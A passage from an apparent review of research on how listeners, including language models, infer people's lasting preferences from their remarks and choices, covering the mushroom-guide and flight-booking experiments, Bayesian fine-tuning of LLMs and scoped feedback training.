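They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. For example, suppose people with one reward give demonstration A twice and B once, while people with another reward give B twice and C four times. One model has these frequencies exactly right, while a second wrongly predicts that people with the second reward give B more often than C. The exact model assigns the data four times the probability that the wrong model does, but it is worse at inferring the reward behind each B. After a B, it assigns the two rewards equal probability, while the wrong model assigns more to the second reward, which is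 the true one for two of the three Bs.

The wrong model does better here because the robot's prior is also wrong. The robot gives the two rewards equal prior probability, although the second accounts for six of the nine demonstrations, and the model's error happens to compensate. With the right prior, the exact model would do better. A wrong prior could also mislead the latent-horizon listener, whose conclusions depend on a prior over horizons as well as one over weights.

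The listener infers the horizon H but takes the rest of the speaker model as given. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they choose, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. In the mushroom game, a helpful guide with weights w would say the same things, at every patch and every horizon, as a guide with weights −w who wanted the tourist to do badly. No number of remarks could distinguish the two, so the listener has to assume that the guide is helpful.

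Smaller errors in the model matter too. The simulated speaker doesn't care about truth, so after hearing "spotted is +1" the listener still thinks spots may well be worth +2. People do care about truth, and a listener who knew that could learn more from the same words.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the relation between preferences and behaviour, so the important question is how much error the inference can tolerate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that someone trying to mislead the learner could construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also find that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the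 error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of a robot misjudging how far ahead a person plans. The person, in a grid world, looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the reward at the bottom, and goes there. The robot assumes she looked further, so it infers that she doesn't think the reward at the top is much better. In the paper's simulations, wrong assumptions about how the person makes decisions hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

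The guide's silence about green is evidence only if the guide could have mentioned it. In the worked example, suppose the guide thinks only about the later patch, but there is an even chance that mentioning green never occurred to them. The probability that green is worth +2 then falls only to 35 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Being unsure of the horizon made the tourist about equally cautious.

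Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of mistake in learning from demonstrations in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper pack, and a robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In their simulations, such mistakes often did no harm. The worst results came when the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and the best option was one that only the robot considered. The robot could then infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

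The mushroom game has 39 utterances, but nobody can list everything a speaker might have said in ordinary language. A traveller booking a flight, for example, could have mentioned the airline, the price, the legroom, or a connection they once missed.

After a single remark, the tourist's prior over the guide's horizon still matters a lot. If the tourist in the worked example starts out 90 per cent sure that the guide thinks only about the present, the probability that green is worth +2 ends up at 47 per cent. If the tourist starts out 90 per cent sure that the guide thinks only about the future, the same remark leaves it at 13 per cent.

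A listener who meets the same speaker repeatedly can learn how much to infer from what the speaker leaves out, provided the speaker's habits stay the same. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails* with a block-building game, although the omissions in it depend on the speaker's reliability, not on a horizon. Two speakers, Pia and Lisa, sometimes leave out the colour or number of blocks. The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the structure just built, which is always right for Pia but wrong in 8 out of 12 cases for Lisa.

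Three models from 2025 were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's. On a four-point scale, the difference was 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three stayed confident about both speakers' complete instructions, so their doubts about what Lisa left out didn't extend to what she said.

In a second version, the models earned 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one, and could ask a question by giving up 5 points. With Lisa, the natural guess would lose an average of 3.3 points, while asking would net 5. With Pia, the guess would earn 10. A model that had learned the difference would always question Lisa and never Pia. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of either speaker. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions, and Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5.

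People playing the original game received no answers to their questions. Those who asked anyway did so in 37 per cent of trials with Lisa and 28 per cent with Pia.

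## An experiment with human speakers

The guides in the simulations choose their words by formula. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues also tested whether people do something similar. They asked people to play the guide, then tested what each kind of listener could learn from the remarks.

### The guide's task

Each participant advised 28 tourists. For each tourist, the screen showed a patch with three mushrooms and the tourist's itinerary. The tourist would visit either that patch alone (a horizon of 1) or that patch and then one or three others that the participant couldn't see (horizons of 2 and 4). Participants knew they could accompany the tourist only to the first patch, and they had to choose "the most helpful utterance". The "Instruct Them" button opened a menu of nine instructions, and the "Teach Them" button opened menus for building a description. Participants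 never found out which mushrooms the tourists picked.

The researchers divided the 84 possible patches into three sets of 28 and gave each participant one set. They also shuffled the values, so that for some participants stripes might be better than spots, or texture might matter more than colour. This kept a preference for talking about colour from distorting the results. Participants could open a window with all the values at any time. For the analysis, the researchers translated every remark back to the usual mushroom values.

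Choosing among 30 possible descriptions would have taken more effort than choosing among nine instructions. The researchers therefore dropped red, solid and the value 0, leaving four features with four values each, or 16 descriptions. This also removed some false but useful descriptions, such as "solid is +2". Green and blue already had the highest and lowest values on the menu, so guides could exaggerate mainly about textures.

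### Who counted

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Anyone who failed a quiz on the mushroom values left early with $2, and the rest finished and received $4. Besides the 28 tourists, participants advised eight more as an attention check. In these trials they had to describe spots or stripes and chose only the value, from −1 to +1. The researchers excluded anyone who gave the true value fewer than seven times out of eight, which left 99 people and 2,772 remarks.

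This rule could make people look more truthful than they are, since it keeps only those who reliably state true values. A guide who cared only about the tourist's reward would still have passed, because the researchers chose check trials in which the true value led to a good mushroom, and +2 wasn't available. The rule also seems to have excluded very few people. Payments came to $444, which fits 103 people being paid $4 and 16 being paid $2. If so, only four people passed the quiz and then failed the attention check. Even if all four had exaggerated constantly, they would have added only 112 remarks to the 2,772.

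### What the guides said

Participants gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. As the model predicts, they favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for tourists visiting more. The distribution of their remarks changed a lot between one patch and two (χ²(26, N = 1,856) = 336.1, p < .001) and much less between two and four (χ²(26, N = 1,833) = 40.3, p = .04). Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones, was about 0.43 for the first change and 0.15 for the second. The horizon formula also gives reason to expect a smaller second change, because the visible patch's weight falls from 1 to 1/2 and then only to 1/4.

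Both tests treat every remark as independent, although each participant made 28 of them. That hardly matters for the first result, but it means the second is weak evidence that people distinguished between two patches and four.

Nearly all of the 99 participants used both instructions and descriptions. The number is 96 in the paper's main text but 93 in the appendix, which lists three people who gave only instructions and three who gave only descriptions. The figure of 96 may come from subtracting only one of those groups. Preferences varied substantially, but virtually all participants moved towards descriptions as the itinerary grew.

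The instructions nearly always named a mushroom with a positive value. Of all the instructions, 43 per cent named the spotted green, the best of the nine kinds, although it appears in only a third of the patches. People were probably more willing to give an instruction when it was there. That would be sensible, since "take the spotted green one" is also the instruction that helps most at later patches.

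The descriptions were nearly always true. Participants regularly said "spotted is +1" even when "spotted is +2" would have earned the tourist more. A handful of descriptions were false, such as "spotted is −1", which would have discouraged the tourist from choosing a good texture.

### What the listeners earned

Sumers and colleagues gave all 2,772 remarks to five simulated listeners and calculated how much each listener would earn, on average, at an unseen patch:

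| Listener | Reward per unseen patch |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 |

A tourist who hears nothing earns 0, and one who knows all the values earns 1.75. After a single remark from an ordinary person, the best of these listeners therefore earns a little over half of what it would with full knowledge. Sumers and colleagues conclude that their listener "successfully recovers humans' reward functions", but this test measures earnings, and a listener can earn a good deal with some of the weights wrong.

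The pragmatic listeners also need a value for the speaker's β. The researchers tried whole numbers from 1 to 10 on the same remarks and chose 3, which suited the listeners that are given the horizon or infer it. The two listeners that assume a horizon used the same value, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage.

### Why inferring the horizon beat knowing it

The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.011 more than the one that knew it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.017. The difference is tiny, but its direction is surprising, because the listener that knew the horizon had the same model of the speaker and one more fact. In Sumers and colleagues' earlier simulations, which used the same mushroom values, knowing the horizon worked best. The result probably reversed because people don't follow the model of the speaker exactly.

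A listener that knows H = 4 may infer too much from an instruction like "take the spotted red one", as the listeners that assumed too long a horizon did in the simulations. The number of patches a guide had in mind could differ from the number on the screen, and the wording is evidence of the number in mind. A listener that infers the horizon can therefore conclude from such an instruction that the guide was thinking only about the patch in view. That would be right for some guides, such as the three who gave only instructions whatever the itinerary.

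The results for other values of β fit this explanation. With β = 1, the listener expects a very erratic speaker, and knowing the horizon worked better than inferring it (0.87 against 0.85). The two worked equally well at β = 2, and inferring was better by about 0.02 from β = 4 upwards. The more closely a listener expects people to follow the model, the more it gains from being able to attribute an odd remark to an unexpected horizon instead of unusual weights.

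### Why assuming a long horizon beat assuming a short one

Milli and Dragan advised assuming that a person isn't teaching unless there is reason to think otherwise. In this experiment, the listener that assumed H = 4 earned 0.91, and the one that assumed H = 1 earned only 0.83.

The mix of itineraries explains much of this. The sample sizes in the two tests imply 939 remarks for tourists visiting one patch, 917 for two and 916 for four. A listener that assumes H = 4 is right for about a third of the remarks and not far off for another third. A listener that assumes H = 1 is also right for about a third, but for the rest it wrongly supposes that the guide cared only about the first patch.

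The two mistakes also have different consequences. A listener that assumes H = 1 learns nothing from "green is +2" at a patch of red mushrooms, although the remark would earn a literal listener 1.28 per unseen patch. Reading too much into an instruction meant for one patch usually loses less, because obeying an instruction literally earns at most 0.75 at unseen patches.

The order could well have been different if most tourists had visited a single patch. When all the simulated speakers had a horizon of 1, the listeners that assumed a longer horizon did worse than the literal listener. The safer assumption therefore depends on how often people intend their remarks to apply beyond a single choice, and the experimenters set that frequency in this experiment.

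### Instructions and descriptions

Compared with the literal listener, the one that infers the horizon gained 0.15 per unseen patch. This average combines two opposite results:

| Form | Number of remarks | Change in reward from pragmatic inference |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,203 | +0.42 |
| Descriptions | 1,569 | −0.07 |

All of the benefit came from instructions. The tourist would have done slightly better to take descriptions literally, and these made up more than half of what people said. A listener that reasoned about instructions but took descriptions literally would have earned about 0.98, more than any of the five listeners in the table.

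Sumers and colleagues attribute the loss on descriptions to the speaker model, which assumes the guide doesn't care about truth. The real guides meant what they said, so the listener discounted good information. One remedy is to give the simulated speaker a preference for truth, as Sumers and colleagues did in separate experiments on truthfulness.

The gain on instructions should also be interpreted with caution, because the literal listener makes poor use of them. When the named mushroom is missing, it doesn't favour others with the same colour or texture. A tourist with no model of the guide could do better by valuing each of the named mushroom's two features at +1 and every other feature at 0. If the named mushroom is worth v, this tourist earns about 0.43v at unseen patches, while the literal listener earns 0.25v. After "take the spotted green one", the tourist earns 1.28 and the literal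 listener 0.75.

This crude rule would have gained roughly 0.33 to 0.43 per instruction, because 43 per cent of the instructions named the spotted green mushroom and nearly all the others named one worth +1 or +2. The pragmatic listener gained 0.42, so much of its advantage may come from generalising over features rather than from reasoning about why the guide spoke. Testing the listener against this rule would show how much the reasoning adds.

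### Adding the tourist's own experience

The tourists so far have relied entirely on the guide, but Sumers and colleagues also simulated tourists who learn from the mushrooms they eat. They measured each tourist's regret, which is the difference in value between the best mushroom in a patch and the one the tourist picks, added up over all the patches. Picking a mushroom worth +1 when the best one is worth +3 adds 2 to the total, and a tourist who always picks the best mushroom has a regret of 0. Since the best mushroom is worth 1.75 on average, a tourist who picks at random has a regret of about 44 after 25 patches.

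The simulated tourists used Thompson sampling, so at each patch they acted on one randomly drawn set of weights. The reward they observed included random noise, so one meal didn't settle what a mushroom was worth. The guide's remark changed how likely they were to draw each set of weights. The researchers ran the simulation five times for every remark, which gives 13,860 runs for each listener:

| Tourist | Regret after 25 choices |
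|---|---|
| No advice | 12.14 |
| Literal | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 9.55 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 9.42 |

One remark, interpreted by the listener that infers the horizon, lowers regret by 2.59, or 21 per cent. That is about what a tourist loses in one and a half random picks. Over this many choices, experience lowers regret more than advice does. A tourist who earned 0.94 at every patch and never learned anything more would have a regret of about 20, compared with 12.14 for a tourist who learns without any advice.

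Knowing the horizon now works slightly better than inferring it (p = .03). Sumers and colleagues think this is because the listener that infers the horizon remains more uncertain about the weights. A Thompson sampler responds to uncertainty by trying more possibilities, some of which turn out badly. But the four pragmatic listeners perform within 4 per cent of each other, so a wrong assumption about the horizon matters much less when the tourist can learn from mistakes.

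The literal tourist's result depends on it obeying instructions very rigidly. If told to take the solid green mushroom, this tourist keeps taking it even after learning that the spotted green one is probably better. Such instructions help early on but eventually keep the tourist from doing better. Sumers and colleagues point out that more flexible obedience would avoid this. They also describe their simulation settings as arbitrary. If the rewards were noisier, the tourists would learn more slowly on their own and the advice would be more useful.

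### What the game leaves out

The experimenter supplied the values and listed them on the screen, so the participants, as guides, had to pass them on but didn't have to work out what they wanted. In contrast, someone describing their own taste in flights may not know how much they would pay to avoid a stop. The values were also the same for everybody apart from the shuffling, so the experiment tested the listeners on what amounts to a single reward function under different labels.

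Participants also learned beforehand how the tourists would interpret them. They were told that a tourist who couldn't find the named mushroom would choose at random, that "teaching" gives general information about kinds of mushrooms, and that they should consider the itinerary. Given those explanations and buttons marked "Instruct" and "Teach", it isn't surprising that participants taught the tourists who were going on alone. The results show that people can adapt their words to a listener and a horizon described to them. The results are weaker evidence that people do this unprompted, or that they normally expect a listener to take their words literally.

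The menus made the listener's task easier. Every listener knew the meaning of each remark, and the pragmatic ones also knew all 25 things the guide could have said. The guide spoke once, and the tourist couldn't ask anything. The guides also had no reason to consider what a tourist could easily discover alone, although Sumers and colleagues had noted that even young children consider this when deciding what to teach.

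Nobody seems to have published a replication that varies the itinerary. The closest successor is the study by Liu and colleagues, which used language models as guides. Each tourist made only one choice and the guide could give only descriptions, so the study can't show whether a model would switch to more general advice for a tourist with a longer trip.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) addresses the restriction to a single remark. It studies alerts in a time-critical task, with a planner that chooses a sequence of messages as the situation changes. The planner looks ahead over a fixed horizon, but it aims to give the listener accurate beliefs about whatever is currently critical, whereas the mushroom guide aims to increase the listener's reward. The planner also relies on listeners to infer what the alerts leave out.

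## Ordinary language: learning preferences from flight requests

The people who advised the tourists chose from a menu of 25 remarks. Someone booking a flight can say anything, so a listener also has to work out what the words mean. Lin and colleagues studied this with a game in which one person types requests and another books the flights.

### The game

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played in pairs, one as a customer and the other as an assistant. The customer received a reward function that the assistant couldn't see, with a weight for each of eight features: four airlines (American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest), the price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop, and how long before a meeting the flight arrives. Each weight was drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so there were 390,625 possible reward functions. Because the weights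 were random, some customers had to pretend to like high prices or long stops.

Each game had six rounds, all with the same reward function. In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer typed a request for the best one. In each later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant could book one straight away or ask the customer for another request. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20. After a wrong booking, the customer had to describe the right flight.

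An assistant who is right with probability p expects 25p − 100(1 − p) points from booking without asking, which is better than −20 only if p is above 0.64. A new request may also help in later rounds, so a sensible assistant would want to be somewhat surer than that before booking.

The scoring gave customers a reason to reveal their general tastes, and the instructions told them to hope that the assistant would eventually book without their help. As with the tourists' itineraries, the experimenters had decided how far ahead participants should think, so the game can't show how often people think beyond the current booking unprompted.

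Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 requests from 813 games, or just over three per game. If every game ran for all six rounds, the assistants booked correctly without a new request in nearly half the rounds. The researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation. The players in these games had understood each other best, so their requests may be clearer than usual.

### What people typed

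One customer typed "i like the flight that is $64", which identifies a flight and reveals almost nothing else. At the opposite extreme, a customer asked for "any airline but jet blue", added that price and stops were bad, and preferred Delta if it was affordable. Many requests helped identify a flight and also revealed some wider preferences. For example, "One stop that is short" is enough to choose a flight from the list and also suggests what the customer might want next time.

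Even the long lists left out the trade-offs. A customer who says they dislike both stops and high prices hasn't said how much they would pay to avoid a stop, which the assistant needs to know when the direct flight costs more.

### Two motives and the parameter α

The listener in this study assumes that a customer chooses words for one of two reasons, to get the right flight now or to describe their tastes:

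P(u | w, A) = α × P_action(u | w, A) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w)

Here u is the request, w is the customer's weights, and A is the list of flights. P_action is the chance that the customer would use these words to pick out the best flight on the list. It is higher for words that would lead an ordinary instruction-follower to that flight. P_reward is the chance that the customer would use these words to describe the weights, whatever flights are available. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness". The listener applies Bayes' rule using this model of the speaker, and starts each new request from what it concluded after the last one.

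Suppose the only JetBlue flight on a list is also the cheapest, and the listener thinks the customer is equally likely to care only about flying JetBlue or only about price. Either customer would want this flight, and "jetblue one" and "cheapest one" identify it equally well, so a customer who is only trying to get the flight says each half the time. Suppose also that a customer who is describing their tastes names the feature they care about 90 per cent of the time. After "jetblue one", a listener with α = 1, who assumes the customer is only trying to get the flight, still gives the taste for JetBlue a probability of 50 per cent. A listener with α = 0, who assumes the customer is describing their tastes, gives it 90 per cent. With α = 0.5, the probability of saying "jetblue one" is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 for a customer who cares about JetBlue and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 for one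 who cares about price, so the listener gives the taste for JetBlue a probability of 70 per cent.

The parameter α resembles the horizon H, since both control how much the current choice matters to the speaker. But a speaker with a horizon chooses the remark that best serves present and future choices together, which can be a compromise, like the warning about blue mushrooms at H = 4. A guide who acted on one motive or the other would say either "take the spotted red one" or "green is +2", and would hardly ever mention blue.

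The number of bookings left also affects H but not α, which Lin and colleagues kept at 0.5 throughout. The horizon formula would give the current booking a sixth of the weight at the first request, when six bookings remain, and all of the weight by the last round. The real change is probably smaller, because the formula assumes that the speaker can't speak again, and here they can.

One advantage of the mixture over the mushroom model is that P_reward comes from a neural network trained on people's actual requests, so it can capture how people describe their tastes. The mushroom listener relied on a formula for the guide's behavior, and that formula left out people's concern for truth.

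### How well the listener did

Lin and colleagues tested each version of the listener on 1,000 random sets of three flights and counted how often it picked the customer's best flight using its estimated weights. Choosing at random would be right a third of the time.

| Listener | Accuracy on unseen flights |
|---|---|
| Action-only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward-only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
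| Oracle that picks the better of action-only and reward-only each round | 62.9% |

The action-only listener identifies which flight the customer means and then infers the weights from that flight, as most earlier systems did. A listener that combined both kinds of evidence scored 6.3 percentage points higher than this one, but only 1.3 points higher than one that used only the description. For comparison, a listener given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2 per cent.

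These figures are useful for comparing kinds of evidence, but they don't indicate what a current assistant could do. The listener used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to interpret the words, and it identified the right flight for only 74 per cent of the evaluation requests. At 59.1 per cent, a listener that always booked without asking would average about −26 points a round, slightly worse than one that always asked.

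Reasoning about the speaker helped. Two versions that predicted the weights directly from the words, without modelling which words a customer would choose, scored 53.6 and 52.7 per cent. The reward-only listener, which is the fairest comparison because it also ignores the flight, scored four to five points higher. To calculate how likely a request was, the listener compared it with short requests from the training data, which is one practical approach when nobody can list everything a speaker might have said.

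### Is "the cheap jetblue flight" a taste?

Lin and colleagues give "i like the cheap jetblue flight" as an example of a request that is hard to interpret. The customer may like JetBlue and low prices in general, or may want this flight for another reason and mention the airline and price only to identify it.

The other flights on the list can help show whether a request reflects the customer's tastes. Suppose the list has a cheap JetBlue flight, an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight. The customer needs both "cheap" and "JetBlue" to single out the first, even if they chose it only because it arrives early, so the words are weak evidence of their tastes. If the list has only one JetBlue flight, "cheap" isn't needed to identify it. The word is then better evidence that the customer cares about price, though not proof, because people often add words they don't need.

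A listener with a fixed α can already make some of these distinctions. Its conclusion is a weighted average of the action-only and reward-only listeners' conclusions, and the weights depend on how likely the words are under each motive. If customers would use a phrase once in 100 times when identifying the flight and once in 1,000 when describing their tastes, a listener that starts at α = 0.5 gives the action-only conclusion 91 per cent of the weight.

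The oracle's 62.9 per cent suggests that better judgement of individual requests could add up to 3.8 points, at least for a method that picks one interpretation and ignores the other. A real system would probably gain less, because the oracle used the customer's true weights to choose whichever listener was more accurate. Choosing the better of two imperfect estimates in this way raises the average even if the request gives no clue about which one is better.

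The requests also show that the oracle did more than sort them by how widely they applied. The action-only listener had some of its largest advantages on "the cheaper the better" and "like american airlines best", which both sound like general tastes. It probably did better because the chosen flight revealed more about the other features than these short requests did. The reward-only listener had its largest advantage on long lists of likes and dislikes. A request can therefore express a lasting taste and still be less informative than the flight it refers to, so an assistant has to judge both how widely a remark applies and how much it reveals.

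*MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for booking cinema tickets that uses GPT-5.4 to check every message for preferences. An explicit wish counts as a preference, but picking an option does not. The assistant records each wish as either a firm requirement or something to satisfy if possible, along with the booking steps to which it applies. It then uses this record to sort, filter or highlight the options.

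In an experiment with 33 people, final bookings made with the system left fewer firm requirements unmet than those made with an ordinary chatbot, but people didn't finish significantly faster or succeed significantly more often. The experiment tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the rule contributed. The rule avoids inferring too much from a click, but it discards evidence that becomes valuable over many bookings.

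### What repeated requests add

After only one or two requests, Lin and colleagues' listener learned more from the speaker's words than from the choice of flight. People tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about, whose weights are the most important to know, whereas a single choice of flight fits many different sets of weights.

As requests accumulated, the words added less because customers kept naming the same extreme features, but the flights kept providing new information. If a customer prefers flight a to flight b, then w · φ(a) ≥ w · φ(b), and this constrains the weight of every feature on which the two differ, whether the customer mentioned it or not. In one of the study's examples, the customer's words gave the listener evidence about price and stops. The customer didn't mention arrival time, but the listener could infer from the flight that they wanted to arrive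 well before the meeting.

Choices can also reveal trade-offs that requests leave out. Suppose a traveller takes JetBlue when it costs $50 more than an otherwise identical Delta flight, but takes Delta when JetBlue costs $200 more. Flying JetBlue instead of Delta is then worth between $50 and $200 to them. The requests "jetblue one" and "the delta flight" don't mention prices, but a listener who also sees the lists of flights can infer this range.

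The results follow this pattern. The combined listener's advantage over the action-only one generally shrank with more requests, while its advantage over the reward-only one grew and was statistically significant from the fifth request. When the researchers skipped the rounds in which the listener had misidentified the flight, the combined listener's lead over the reward-only one after six requests rose by about four points, to six. They suggest letting customers click on the flight they want as well as describe it, which would remove this source of error.

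### Language models and the words

Most later studies of the flight task with large language models leave out the customer's own requests. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did use requests, which they took from Lin and colleagues' dataset. They had GPT-4 list the features that each request mentioned, and treated the rest as irrelevant to the choice. They then created new comparisons from each existing pair of flights by swapping the values of the unmentioned features and assuming that the customer's preference would stay the same. Together with direct questions about individual features, this produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than the standard method, which learns only from which option people prefer.

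Peng and colleagues distinguish between assuming that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant in general and assuming that it is irrelevant only for this comparison and these values. They chose the narrower assumption because it is more cautious. If two flights both cost $300 and the customer doesn't mention price, a learner using this assumption draws no conclusion about price, because swapping equal prices changes nothing. The broader assumption would lead it to conclude that price never matters.

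The narrower assumption can still be too strong. Suppose a customer chooses a $200 JetBlue flight over a $250 Delta flight and mentions only the airline. The assumption implies that they would also choose JetBlue at $250 over Delta at $200. That is wrong if flying JetBlue is worth only $30 more to them than flying Delta.

### Language models that learn from choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version of the task, with four features (departure time, duration, stops and price) and 624 simulated customers. In each of five rounds, a language model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. The customer never described the flight or gave a reason, so the model could learn only from choices.

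The standard of comparison was a program that started with all 624 reward functions equally likely and ruled out those that conflicted with the customer's choices. Its accuracy on new flights rose from 58 per cent after one round to 81 per cent after five. The language models, from 2024 and 2025, ended between 37 per cent (Gemma 2 9B) and 58 per cent (Llama 3 70B), and most improved little after the first round. People who played the assistant improved from 39 to 47 per cent.

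Qiu and colleagues then trained some copies of three of the smaller models to imitate an assistant that always knew the right flight, and others to imitate the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. Imitating the program worked better. Gemma 2 9B reached 76 per cent accuracy this way, compared with 61 per cent when trained on the right answers. A likely reason is that nobody can know the right flight in the early rounds, so the program's guesses are a better example of how to use limited evidence. The training also carried over to choosing hotels, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to 66 per cent, and to online shopping, where it rose from 54 to 73 per cent.

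Before training Gemma, the researchers also gave it a written summary of what the Bayesian program had inferred about the customer. Its accuracy barely rose, from 37 to 38 per cent. Inferring the preferences was therefore only part of this small model's problem, because it also failed to apply preferences it had in writing.

When 500 real people, rather than simulated customers, stated their preferences and chose flights, the untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve with experience. Many people want similar things, such as a low price, so a model can do well by guessing what the average customer wants. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, say a typical shortcut of untrained models is to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. That shortcut would fail in Lin and colleagues' game, where customers were as likely to want high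 prices as low ones.

People's choices also didn't always match the preferences they had stated. The models trained on the Bayesian program did better than the program with these customers. The program permanently rules out any reward function that conflicts with even one choice, so a single careless choice can make it discard the right function.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, tested whether the trained models had learned to represent the customer's preferences internally. Gemma trained on the Bayesian program matched the program's recommendations 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on right answers. The researchers could read estimates of the customer's preferences from the internal activity of both versions. When they used these estimates to calculate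 explicitly which flight was best, agreement rose by 2 percentage points for the version trained on the program and by 9 for the other. The version trained on right answers had therefore learned more about the customer's preferences than it was using in its recommendations.

The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to resemble what it would be when serving a customer with a different preference. The version trained on the program often changed its recommendations to match the new preference, while the other version did so at a rate close to chance. This is evidence that the first version uses what it has inferred, although only partly, and again only from choices.

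In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the customer again uses words, this time to answer an assistant's questions. The assistant, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, is given five past choices among flights with eight features and must predict the sixth. Before predicting, it can ask questions with a fixed set of answers. It estimates how much the answer to each question would improve its expected result, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the customer. Across this task and three others, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

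The assistants in Lin and colleagues' game faced the same decision whenever they considered giving up 20 points for another request. But the answer to a multiple-choice question is easier to interpret than a request someone types to get a flight. If the assistant asks whether the customer generally prefers JetBlue, it doesn't have to guess whether the answer applies to the next booking.

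## One-off requests and lasting preferences in language-model assistants and robots

An assistant that books flights for months needs some record of what the traveller has told it. One common solution is a memory, a store of short notes about the user that the program adds to later conversations. Suppose the traveller picked "the JetBlue one" from three flights and the assistant saved the note "prefers JetBlue". The note omits that JetBlue operated only one of those flights, so the traveller may have named the airline just to identify the flight. Once the list of flights is gone, the assistant can't recover this by reasoning about the speaker. A literal listener repeats the named action, takes exaggerations at face value and ignores whatever nobody mentioned, and these mistakes can then affect every later booking.

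To reuse a remark well, an assistant has to judge how long the speaker meant it to last and which tasks the speaker meant it to cover. Neither answer settles the other:

| Remark | How long it lasts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Get me an aisle seat this time" | One booking | That booking |
| "My back is bad this month, so nothing that means sitting for hours" | A month | Flights, meetings, cinema tickets |
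| "When I fly for work, book refundable tickets" | Until further notice | Work trips |
| "Always ask before spending more than $500" | Until further notice | Everything |

The horizon H in the mushroom game doesn't separate one-off requests from lasting preferences, because H only counts future decisions and the game draws them all from the same distribution.

An assistant can miss a preference that applies or use one that doesn't. Users tend to notice the first error because they have to repeat themselves, but they may never notice the second. For example, a traveller who is shown only JetBlue flights doesn't know which flights the assistant left out.

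### Feedback used in training

One way to make a remark last is to train the model on it. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and found that existing methods overgeneralized. Methods that made a model follow the feedback better where it applied also changed the model's behaviour more where the feedback didn't apply.

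The C3PO method turns a single sentence of feedback into training prompts. For example, one piece of feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, where the feedback applies, such as a request for a basic queue class in Python. It also writes near-scope prompts, which resemble the in-scope ones but shouldn't trigger the feedback, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. Out-of-scope prompts, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began, come from a general dataset.

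For each in-scope prompt, the model writes its usual answer and then revises it to follow the feedback. Training moves the model towards the revised answer and away from the usual one, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to learn from pairs of better and worse answers. For all the other prompts, the model trains on its own original answers, so that its behaviour there stays the same. The quantity that training minimises is

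L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near-scope)

L_SFT is lower the more probable the model makes its original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects them.

The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral 7B, a small model. They wrote half of the feedback themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the table, a score of 1 in the middle column would mean that the new answers follow the feedback much better than the original model's answers did. A score of 0 in the last column would mean no change where the feedback doesn't apply.

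| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with written reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Training on revised answers and on unchanged answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
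| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

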